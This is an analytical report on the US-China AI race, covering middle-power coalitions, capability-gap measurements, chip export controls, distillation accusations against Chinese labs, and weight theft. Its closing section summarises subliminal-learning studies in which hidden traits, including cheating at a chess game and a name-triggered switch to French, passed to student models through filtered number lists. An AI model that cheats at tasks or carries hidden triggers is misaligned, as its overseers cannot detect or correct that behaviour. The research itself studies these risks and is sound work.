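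President Xi Jinping wants to build international institutions around China's open-source AI. In September 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that China would lead an open-source AI community for BRICS, a group of eleven emerging economies that includes India, Russia and the UAE. He offered training courses, a shared cloud platform, and help with building and using language models. The members' joint declaration mentioned neither the community nor the platform, but China will chair the group in 2027 and could propose them again, according to The Indian Express' *China wants to create a BRICS open-source AI ecosystem*. India would have to fit any such scheme around its own national models. Xi has had more success with the World AI Cooperation Organisation, based in Shanghai. Its 29 founding signatories include Russia, Brazil and Indonesia but no EU country, according to ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping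 Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026).

Countries can also pool their resources. On 2 December 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory. Macron's office values the first phase at more than €1 billion, with private partners contributing €800 million in money, computing time and engineering help over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*. The seven governments are considering adding 100 million chip-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night, three times as many as Mistral used for Large 4. The laboratory will look for new approaches, such as models that predict how a physical scene will change, and does not plan to compete with the American chatbots.

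The UAE used investment to bargain for chips. In May 2025 its government agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home, and American officials moved to allow chip sales. The EU can offer access to its market. After a trade deal with Washington, the Commission signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories. The Netherlands has even more leverage because ASML, a Dutch company, is the only one that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. So far, however, the Dutch government has used its control over their export to support American restrictions on China.

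Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests that India, France and Japan could form an alliance and threaten to switch suppliers whenever Washington restricts access. The threat is fairly credible for models, since good Chinese and European ones are free to download. It is much weaker for chips, because no other supplier could quickly replace Nvidia.

### How they could change the contest

Other states that host American or Chinese AI systems would have those systems within physical reach. The Emirati government could cut power to Stargate UAE in a dispute, or learn a great deal about what runs there. Hosts can also help China, since some overseas data centres rent chips to Chinese firms that could not import them. Hosts also become targets. During the war that began in February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the UAE. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes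 to War* (Gupta, 2026) calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure.

Other powers help pay for the race as customers. American developers recover part of their high computing costs from foreign subscribers, and lose that revenue when the US government cuts those subscribers off. Chinese developers earn less from their open-weight models, but each foreign company that builds on Qwen or DeepSeek has less reason to buy American models.

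Other powers could together press the two leading powers to slow down. In autumn 2026 twenty countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, issued a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier models. Australia, Canada, Singapore and the UAE signed. Britain did not, although Chatham House reported that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had promised the UN General Assembly that Britain would lead work on a global agreement. The signatories cannot compel either leading power to slow down, but a wider coalition could withhold ASML's machines and South Korea's memory chips.

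A third state could also threaten to sabotage a project that came close to a decisive strategic advantage. No government has publicly made such a threat against an American or Chinese AI project. Russia might have the strongest motive, because it is unlikely to reach the frontier and would be badly exposed if the United States or China could neutralise its nuclear weapons. Britain and France also have capable hackers and nuclear forces, though they would be threatening an ally if the project were American. Because several states could make such a threat, an agreement between Washington and Beijing might not be enough to protect either project.

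### Prospects for a third frontier project by 2030

None of these countries seems likely to run a frontier project alone by 2030. South Korea has the largest announced supply of chips for its size, but it aims only to come close to the leaders. The Gulf states could afford a lot of hardware, but they would need American licences and many more researchers. Leicht concludes that no single middle power could both pay for a frontier project and withstand American pressure to stop.

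The best candidate is a group built around the EU. Leicht proposes starting with the EU, Canada and Australia, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, since all three depend on American security guarantees. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* gives his cost estimate as about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure for a modern Manhattan Project and over ten times the public money offered for the gigafactories. Europe could afford it, since it is well under 1% of Europe's annual output. But the coalition would have to start almost at once, buy most of its chips from American companies, and keep its members from accepting better offers from Washington. The gigafactories will probably open in 2028 or 2029, and no government has committed money on the scale Leicht describes.

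A model slightly behind the frontier is much easier to build. Mistral used 3,800 chips to build one that competes with the best open-weight models, and a well-funded European or Korean developer could probably stay that close to the frontier until 2030. Staying close might matter little if AI systems come to do most AI research. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that the best AI would then also improve the fastest, so the leader's advantage could only grow.

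## How far China is behind, and what chips have to do with it

The best Chinese models are roughly half a year behind the best American ones, and the gap has probably grown since the summer of 2026. Published estimates run from six weeks to 14 months, because analysts have tested different models on different tasks at different times. Some of China's leading developers train on American chips they rent abroad, and in November 2026 the US government moved to cut off those rentals.

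### The main measurements

Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed the leading American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The shortest gap was four months, and the longest was 14, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook the original GPT-4. The comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score for each model. Every model that led the index in those years was American. To measure the gap on a given day, Epoch AI's researchers take the best Chinese model released so far and look up when the leading American model last scored the same or lower, treating scores within one point of each other as equal.

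Stanford HAI reported what sounds like a much smaller gap in March 2026, when the top American model was 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one. That figure comes from a leaderboard where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer.

DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026 and said in its technical paper that V4 was about three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the same model and put it about eight months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.

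CAISI's method comes from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and assumes that a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates both numbers from thousands of results and scales them so that each additional 200 points of ability roughly triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800 points, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a day earlier, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

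Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the strongest Chinese model, on 16 July 2026. A week later, the British and American government institutes UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had given K3 and leading American models, which they did not name, 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and asked for working attacks. K3 scored 32.2%, while the American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Models earned partial credit for steps such as crashing the program. K3 never reached the most serious step, running the attacker's own code on the target, which the American models managed for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

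In a second test, the models attacked a simulated company network through a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the chain once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real targets would be harder. The institutes also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the test compared what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former US official, interprets the results as a gap of about six months in cyber capability. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, the British institute had found earlier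 that month that open-weight models were catching up with closed ones in this field.

By late November the Americans had pulled further ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In July K3 had ranked third on the same index. The gap widened partly because American models improved and partly because Artificial Analysis revised its method to give more weight to tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one of how often a model makes things up. Converting the 18-point gap into months would require rescoring older models with the revised method. Epoch AI's latest estimate puts Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 is stronger than Opus 5.5, so the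 gap to the best American model is probably somewhat larger, and Tom's Hardware suggests up to nine months.

### Why the measurements disagree

Differences between models look smaller when people vote on their answers than when the models are tested on hard tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came second on a leaderboard for building web pages, with a rating of 1,593 to Claude Fable 5's 1,654, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. If the ratings use the usual scale, voters would prefer Fable's page only about 59% of the time. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the same model scored 42% at rewriting whole programs in another programming language, where Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80%. When two web pages both look good, voters choose by taste, whereas the rewritten programs have to pass hidden tests.

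Expressing vote-based gaps as percentages makes them look even smaller. The zero point of these ratings is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink Stanford's 2.7% figure without changing anything about the models.

The choice of benchmarks matters just as much. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own paper, V4 looked as good as American models only two months older. CAISI found it nearly level in competition mathematics, with 97% on one test to GPT-5.5's 100%, but that test was too easy to show much difference between them. On the program-rewriting test, which CAISI keeps private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks, but the blogger scaling01 (2026) noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that none covered hacking, biology or long documents.

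Chinese developers have a financial reason to score well on public tests. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's share price responds to its scores, and many AI companies buy training data aimed at the benchmarks where they are behind. Private tests are therefore a better guide to a model's ability, although outsiders have to trust the tester about what is in them.

Even independent testers can disagree about how far behind a model is. In July, scaling01 calculated that K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on Epoch AI's. More than half of the Artificial Analysis score came from office-style agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 is good at. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from the data, so a high score on an easy one counts for less.

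All of these comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and most customers never got access. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but a company that publishes its best weights soon after training has less in reserve. The American lead is therefore probably longer than these comparisons show.

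### Turning points into months

To convert a gap in points into months, one has to assume a rate of progress:

months behind = 12 × (gap in points) ÷ (points gained per year).

K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index, 5.2 points below the 162.5 scored by Claude Fable 5, the American leader when K3 came out. Epoch AI estimates that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, K3 was about four and a half months behind. The same gap would have been more than ten months at the earlier rate of 6 points a year, and would be two and a half months if progress sped up to 25 points a year.

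Faster progress thus makes the trailing side look closer in time, even though its model is no better. A steady seven-month lag equalled 3.5 points at the old rate of progress and equals about 8 at the new one, so Chinese users could stay seven months behind while the gap in ability grew.

One can check the result without assuming a rate. K3's score falls between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex of 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro of 5 March, which puts it between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. But the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7 points, which on the trend line for American models means a lag of seven months at the low end and three at the high end.

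The size of the gap also depends on how catching up is defined. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, were an average of 8 points behind the best closed ones, and reported this as a four-month gap. Yet OpenAI had taken eight and a half months to gain those 8 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The discrepancy comes largely from Epoch AI's lenient rule for catching up. It resampled its data many times and counted a model as level with an older one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the gap rose to six months.

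These figures all measure how long ago American models were as capable as Chinese models are now. For a contest between AIs, how long Chinese developers will take to reach today's American level matters more. That time corresponds to the lag *L* in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of conquest, and it limits how long American developers could pause without being overtaken. In July scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, or at the end of 2026 if Moonshot and Z.ai kept up their own faster pace. Such forecasts assume that Chinese developers can keep getting chips.

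### What the export controls restrict

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. Chinese companies could no longer freely buy the best chips, and Chinese chipmakers would struggle to produce equivalents.

Nvidia responded by designing chips that stayed just inside the rules. One of them, the H800, exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the H100 but calculated about as fast. DeepSeek used H800s for V3 and R1, the models that made it famous (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). A year after the first controls, the department ruled out the H800 by replacing its test of communication speed with a test of a chip's computing power relative to its area (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*,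 2023).

Nvidia then sold the much weaker H20, until the US government required a licence for that too. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that by August 2025 Chinese officials were themselves warning companies not to buy it because of security and quality concerns.

### Renting chips abroad

A developer in Beijing can use chips that never enter China. For example, a data centre in Malaysia imports Nvidia servers and rents them out. The developer sends it code and training data over the internet, then downloads the trained weights.

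The 2023 rules banned exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting them out. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The White House says that Moonshot trained its K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand.

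On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). A chip's rating is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting a large job among them.

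The limit is low enough to matter. At 40% of top speed, a fairly typical rate, 750 H100s would take more than seven months to do the amount of training that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's January 2026 model. K3 has nearly three times as many weights as K2.5.

Most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, whoever the end user is. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a customer refuses to say who uses its data centre, the supplier must assume that restricted users do. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reported that some operators already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue,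 and that officials will decide case by case. The new rule could therefore be applied strictly or leniently.

The US chip rule is already affecting Chinese companies. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and stepped up its search for capacity in Europe, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. A person familiar with its operations said that the interval could stretch to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

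### The move to Huawei

The Chinese electronics company Huawei makes Ascend chips, the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's. Developers can run finished models on Ascend chips fairly easily. Training is harder, because thousands of chips must work in step for weeks and a fault in one can hold up the rest.

In 2025, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, as officials had urged, but it never completed a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers at its offices. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for running the model, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*. It has since been rewriting its software for Huawei's platform. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* credits Z.ai's February 2026 model to domestic hardware, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the real benchmark will be how well Chinese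 models perform when they are trained entirely on Chinese chips.

Huawei's individual chips are far behind Nvidia's. Its forthcoming Ascend 950DT should reach 2 petaflops at the lowest precision, while Nvidia's Rubin reaches up to 50, according to Tom's Hardware. The gap in memory speed, which often limits how fast a finished model runs, is closer to five to one. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together. In 2025 it showed a cluster of 384 Ascend chips that beat one of Nvidia's 72-chip systems on some measures, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements*. This approach takes a great many chips, and Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, says Chinese factories still cannot supply enough for training. He calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

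### Do the controls slow China down?

Moonshot's behaviour is good evidence that they do. The company has gone to considerable trouble to rent Nvidia chips abroad, which would make little sense if Chinese chips were just as useful. An insider says domestic capacity could not make up for losing the rented chips. The reports of delays are weaker evidence. They come from anonymous sources, and GLM-5.5 was late partly because American companies had made distillation harder.

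Chinese models were 14 months behind in May 2024 and about five months behind in July 2026, even after repeated rounds of restrictions. But those restrictions were leaky. Chinese developers had H800s, H20s and rented servers for much of the past four years, and investigators recently found some of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. The narrowing gap is therefore weak evidence about how tight controls would work, and it cannot show how close China would have come with no controls at all.

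Jin and colleagues offer the most systematic evidence that restrictions encourage self-reliance. They counted how often programmers made their own working copies of open-source language-model projects before and after major American policy announcements. The weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per Chinese project and 0.012 per American project. The Chinese increase is small, about one extra copy per project every seven weeks. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also turned more towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models. The comparison with American projects helps to rule out a worldwide surge of interest, but the Chinese government was promoting open-source AI during the same years, which could also explain the rise.

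Greater efficiency has produced some cheap models. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. But efficiency does not remove the need for chips. American developers can apply the same published methods to far more hardware. K3 is too large for a personal computer and runs mostly on American chips in data centres. McGuire concludes that China has become more reliant on American technology.

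The two effects also occur at different times. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term, while the move to domestic chips makes Chinese developers harder to cut off later. The controls will probably delay China by months in 2027 if officials enforce the rental rule, and by less after that if Huawei can train large models reliably and make enough chips. If superintelligence is only a few years away, those months could matter more than China's later independence. If it takes until the late 2030s, American officials may have gained a short delay but ended up with a competitor that they can no longer slow down.

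Even a Chinese developer that closed the gap in model quality would still be limited by a shortage of chips. With a tenth of a rival's computing power, it could run about a tenth as many copies of an equally good model, so it would have fewer AI workers for research, cyber defence and other work.

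## Copying a rival's model: distillation, theft and combining models

A developer short of chips can partly compensate through distillation, which means training its model on a better model's answers. In 2026 American companies and security agencies accused most of the leading Chinese developers of distilling American models on a huge scale. Distillation passes on much of a model's skill but probably much less of whatever goals it has. Engineers cannot blend two unrelated models into one without further training.

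### How distillation works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. To distil a model, engineers send it many prompts and record its answers. They then train a weaker model, the student, to answer like the stronger one, the teacher.

The training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how far the student is from the teacher. If the engineers have only the teacher's text, the loss for an answer of *N* tokens is

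*L* = −[log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_N],

where *p*₁ is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's first token, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. The loss is zero if the student was certain of every token the teacher wrote, and it grows as the student finds those tokens less likely.

Engineers who can also see the teacher's probabilities can use a more informative loss. At each position in the text it is

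*L* = Σ *t*(*v*) log [*t*(*v*) / *s*(*v*)],

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and *t* and *s* are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The loss is then about 0.18, and it falls to zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The text alone would show only which word the teacher picked. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that students picked up a teacher's preferences in fewer training steps when they learned from probabilities. Companies that sell access to their models usually reveal few of these probabilities or none, so a rival mostly has to work from text.

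### How much it makes up for scarce chips

In January 2025 DeepSeek released several smaller models made by distilling its R1 reasoning model into Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on a hard mathematics competition (AIME), easier mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). A model's active weights are those it uses for each token.

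| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on the easier mathematics, but on GPQA it did little better than guessing, which would score about 25% because each question has four options. Qwen was already good at mathematics, so the high scores aren't entirely due to R1.

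Distillation works best for narrow skills that a teacher model can show in worked steps. Distilled models are often worse at recalling many facts, and developers may have tuned them to particular benchmarks. Distillation alone is unlikely to be enough for long tasks in which a model uses tools and recovers from its mistakes. Developers usually need large-scale reinforcement learning for those tasks, in which the model learns by trial and error.

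In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can make a developer's compute go several times further across a broad range of abilities, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. The evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with about a sixth of the training data, but its developers also used methods other than distillation. The savings seem far larger on the MATH benchmark alone, perhaps a hundredfold or more, so estimates depend heavily on the test used.

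A developer that relies on distillation also stays behind. It has to wait until the leader releases a model, then spend perhaps three months on a training run while the leader keeps advancing. The leader can also keep its best model for itself or for chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The follower needs its own ideas or more chips to overtake the leader.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

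According to Liu's *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (2026), OpenAI sent a congressional committee a memo in February 2026 accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. Later that month Anthropic published a more detailed accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

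Most of the requests were about coding, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and asked it for politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic made its next, larger accusation in June, when it told members of Congress that people affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts to make 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). That is about 640,000 exchanges a day.

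In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that foreign developers were releasing models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). He added that the copies lacked the originals' full capabilities (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026)).

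On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. They accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They also wrote that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training a model left out the cost of data it had taken from American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies were cautious about the Chinese state's role. They thought the state was "likely" aware of the distillation campaigns but did not accuse it of directing them.

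Anthropic's own report that month, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers campaigns from December 2025 to August 2026. According to the American broadcaster WDEZ, the report attributes the campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, including the phone maker Xiaomi, which is not on the agencies' list.

None of the six companies in the advisory answered requests for comment, The Next Web reported. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. In July, after the White House accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build Kimi K3, Beijing replied that China had made its progress independently (The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Beijing has also argued that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a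 monopoly (The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*). Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, made a similar case and said Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). Distillation is common, and American laboratories routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but that doesn't rebut the charge that Chinese companies distilled American models without permission.

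### How strong the evidence is

The evidence that Chinese developers sent Claude millions of disguised requests is fairly strong. Anthropic traced accounts through internet addresses, technical details of the requests that matched public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. Two American companies and three agencies agree on the pattern. But outsiders can't check the underlying records, and Anthropic's accusations help justify the chip controls it has long campaigned for.

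How much these requests contributed to the Chinese models is much less certain. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the public disclosures do not measure this for China's AI sector as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, far more than the roughly 4 billion that are enough to distil R1. If DeepSeek's exchanges were about as long, its 150,000 would have yielded little more than 1 billion tokens, so the figures for Claude alone cannot explain DeepSeek's success. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Since chips are scarce, they would be unlikely to do this if copying were the core of their work.

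The charge about Kimi K3 is particularly doubtful. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), researchers said that evidence of distillation was lacking, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Anthropic had also switched Fable 5 off from 12 June until about the end of the month because of the export order, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Given those dates, Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in training, but they can hardly account for the whole model. Moonshot could have distilled older versions of Claude for much longer.

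The practice will be hard to stop because distillers use the same channels as ordinary customers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but students, programmers and professors there also want it, and a large grey market serves them. Uren reports that resellers offer access at 70 to 90% below the official price, partly because they also sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers. A Chinese laboratory can therefore buy training data without sending Anthropic any requests. The Trump administration had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist in June but held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

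The agencies suggested that American companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. That could spoil a rival's training data, but customers the company wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who takes a model's weights gets the whole model, including abilities that a distiller would not think to ask about. The thief can also take a model that its developer has not released, and train away its safeguards. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A connection of one gigabit per second could carry it out of a data centre in a little over two hours. Some developers therefore cap how fast data can leave the computers that hold their weights.

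Stealing a rival's weights would cut the lag between the two projects to almost nothing, but the lag would then begin to grow again. Weights do not contain the training data or the results of failed experiments, so the thief would still have to work out how to build the next model.

The best-known confirmed losses of model weights were leaks by people with legitimate access. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online after Meta shared it with researchers, and in early 2024 Mistral acknowledged that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Spies and insiders have also taken other AI secrets. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage over files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. In April Anthropic was investigating a claim of unauthorised access to its Mythos model, according to ASIS International's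 *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Such access would let an intruder use the model but wouldn't necessarily give them its weights.

None of these is a confirmed theft of frontier weights by a rival state, and the distillation campaigns collected models' answers rather than their weights. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a competent spy service would keep a success secret, and the victim might not notice or might prefer not to disclose it.

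### Whether a rival's goals come along

A stolen model keeps whatever goals it had until the thief trains it further. What a distilled model inherits depends on the answers it was trained on. A model trained on Claude's ordinary text will pick up some of Claude's manner, opinions and habits of refusal. Whoever makes the copy can filter out what they don't want or train over it later. The Chinese developers in Anthropic's account mostly asked for code and reasoning, and DeepSeek asked for political answers that suited its own censors.

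Filtering a model's outputs may not stop its traits from passing to a model trained on them. In 2025 Alex Cloud and several co-authors reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a second copy of the same base model on the rest. (A base model is the starting point from which developers train different versions.) The second copy came to prefer owls too. The preference did not transfer when the two models had different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

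Cloud and his co-authors explained this by the shared starting point. Suppose the teacher is the base model plus a small change Δ in its weights. Its outputs then differ from the base model's by roughly *J*Δ, where *J* describes how outputs respond to changes in the weights. If a student with the same starting point takes one small step to close that gap, it changes its own weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

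η |*J*Δ|²,

which is never negative. The step therefore tends to pull the student towards the teacher in general, even if the lesson was only about numbers. In an unrelated model the same weights do different jobs, so the change that reproduces the numbers need not have anything to do with owls.

Later experiments showed that more than simple preferences can pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game and trained students on its number lists. The students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on its numbers did the same for 23.5% of such prompts and never for men's names. Students' accuracy at counting letters also rose from 27% to 60% after they trained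 on their teacher's answers to unrelated questions. This skill did not transfer when Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass it from Qwen to Nvidia's Nemotron, a different base model.

Researchers have disagreed about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed the effect to LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. They found that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and mostly vanished when they changed the system prompt. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected part of this in November. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each set-up, a student with the smallest add-on named its teacher's favourite animal, the cat, 87% of the time. A student with all its weights trained did so only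 3% of the time on the same data, but it also showed the effect when given far more examples. A company that distils billions of tokens could have enough examples to produce the effect this way.

A shared base model makes a student much more likely to pick up its teacher's preferences, though it isn't strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of trials with small models. Between copies of one model, 97% of students ended up favouring the teacher's animal more than any student in the control group did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. Between two unrelated families, Pythia and OLMo, only 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities picked up a preference in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Much of this effect probably came through the probabilities of the animals' names. In one test between two sizes of Pythia, almost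 none of the preference survived when the names were left out of the loss.

Consistent with this, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the internal signature of a trait carried over between two variants of OLMo 3, but not between different model families. Preferences have passed between families through ordinary written answers, but Feng and colleagues agree with researchers who attribute this to faint hints in those answers that a careful reader can often spot.

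A Chinese model distilled from Claude's text has therefore probably absorbed many of Claude's skills and some of its visible habits, but few of its hidden traits. This is uncertain because the experiments used models far smaller than Claude and tested traits far simpler than a long-term goal. Hidden traits pass more easily when one developer builds directly on another's weights, as Cursor did with Kimi. On current evidence, they are more likely to spread from Chinese open-weight models to American products than from Claude's answers to Chinese models.

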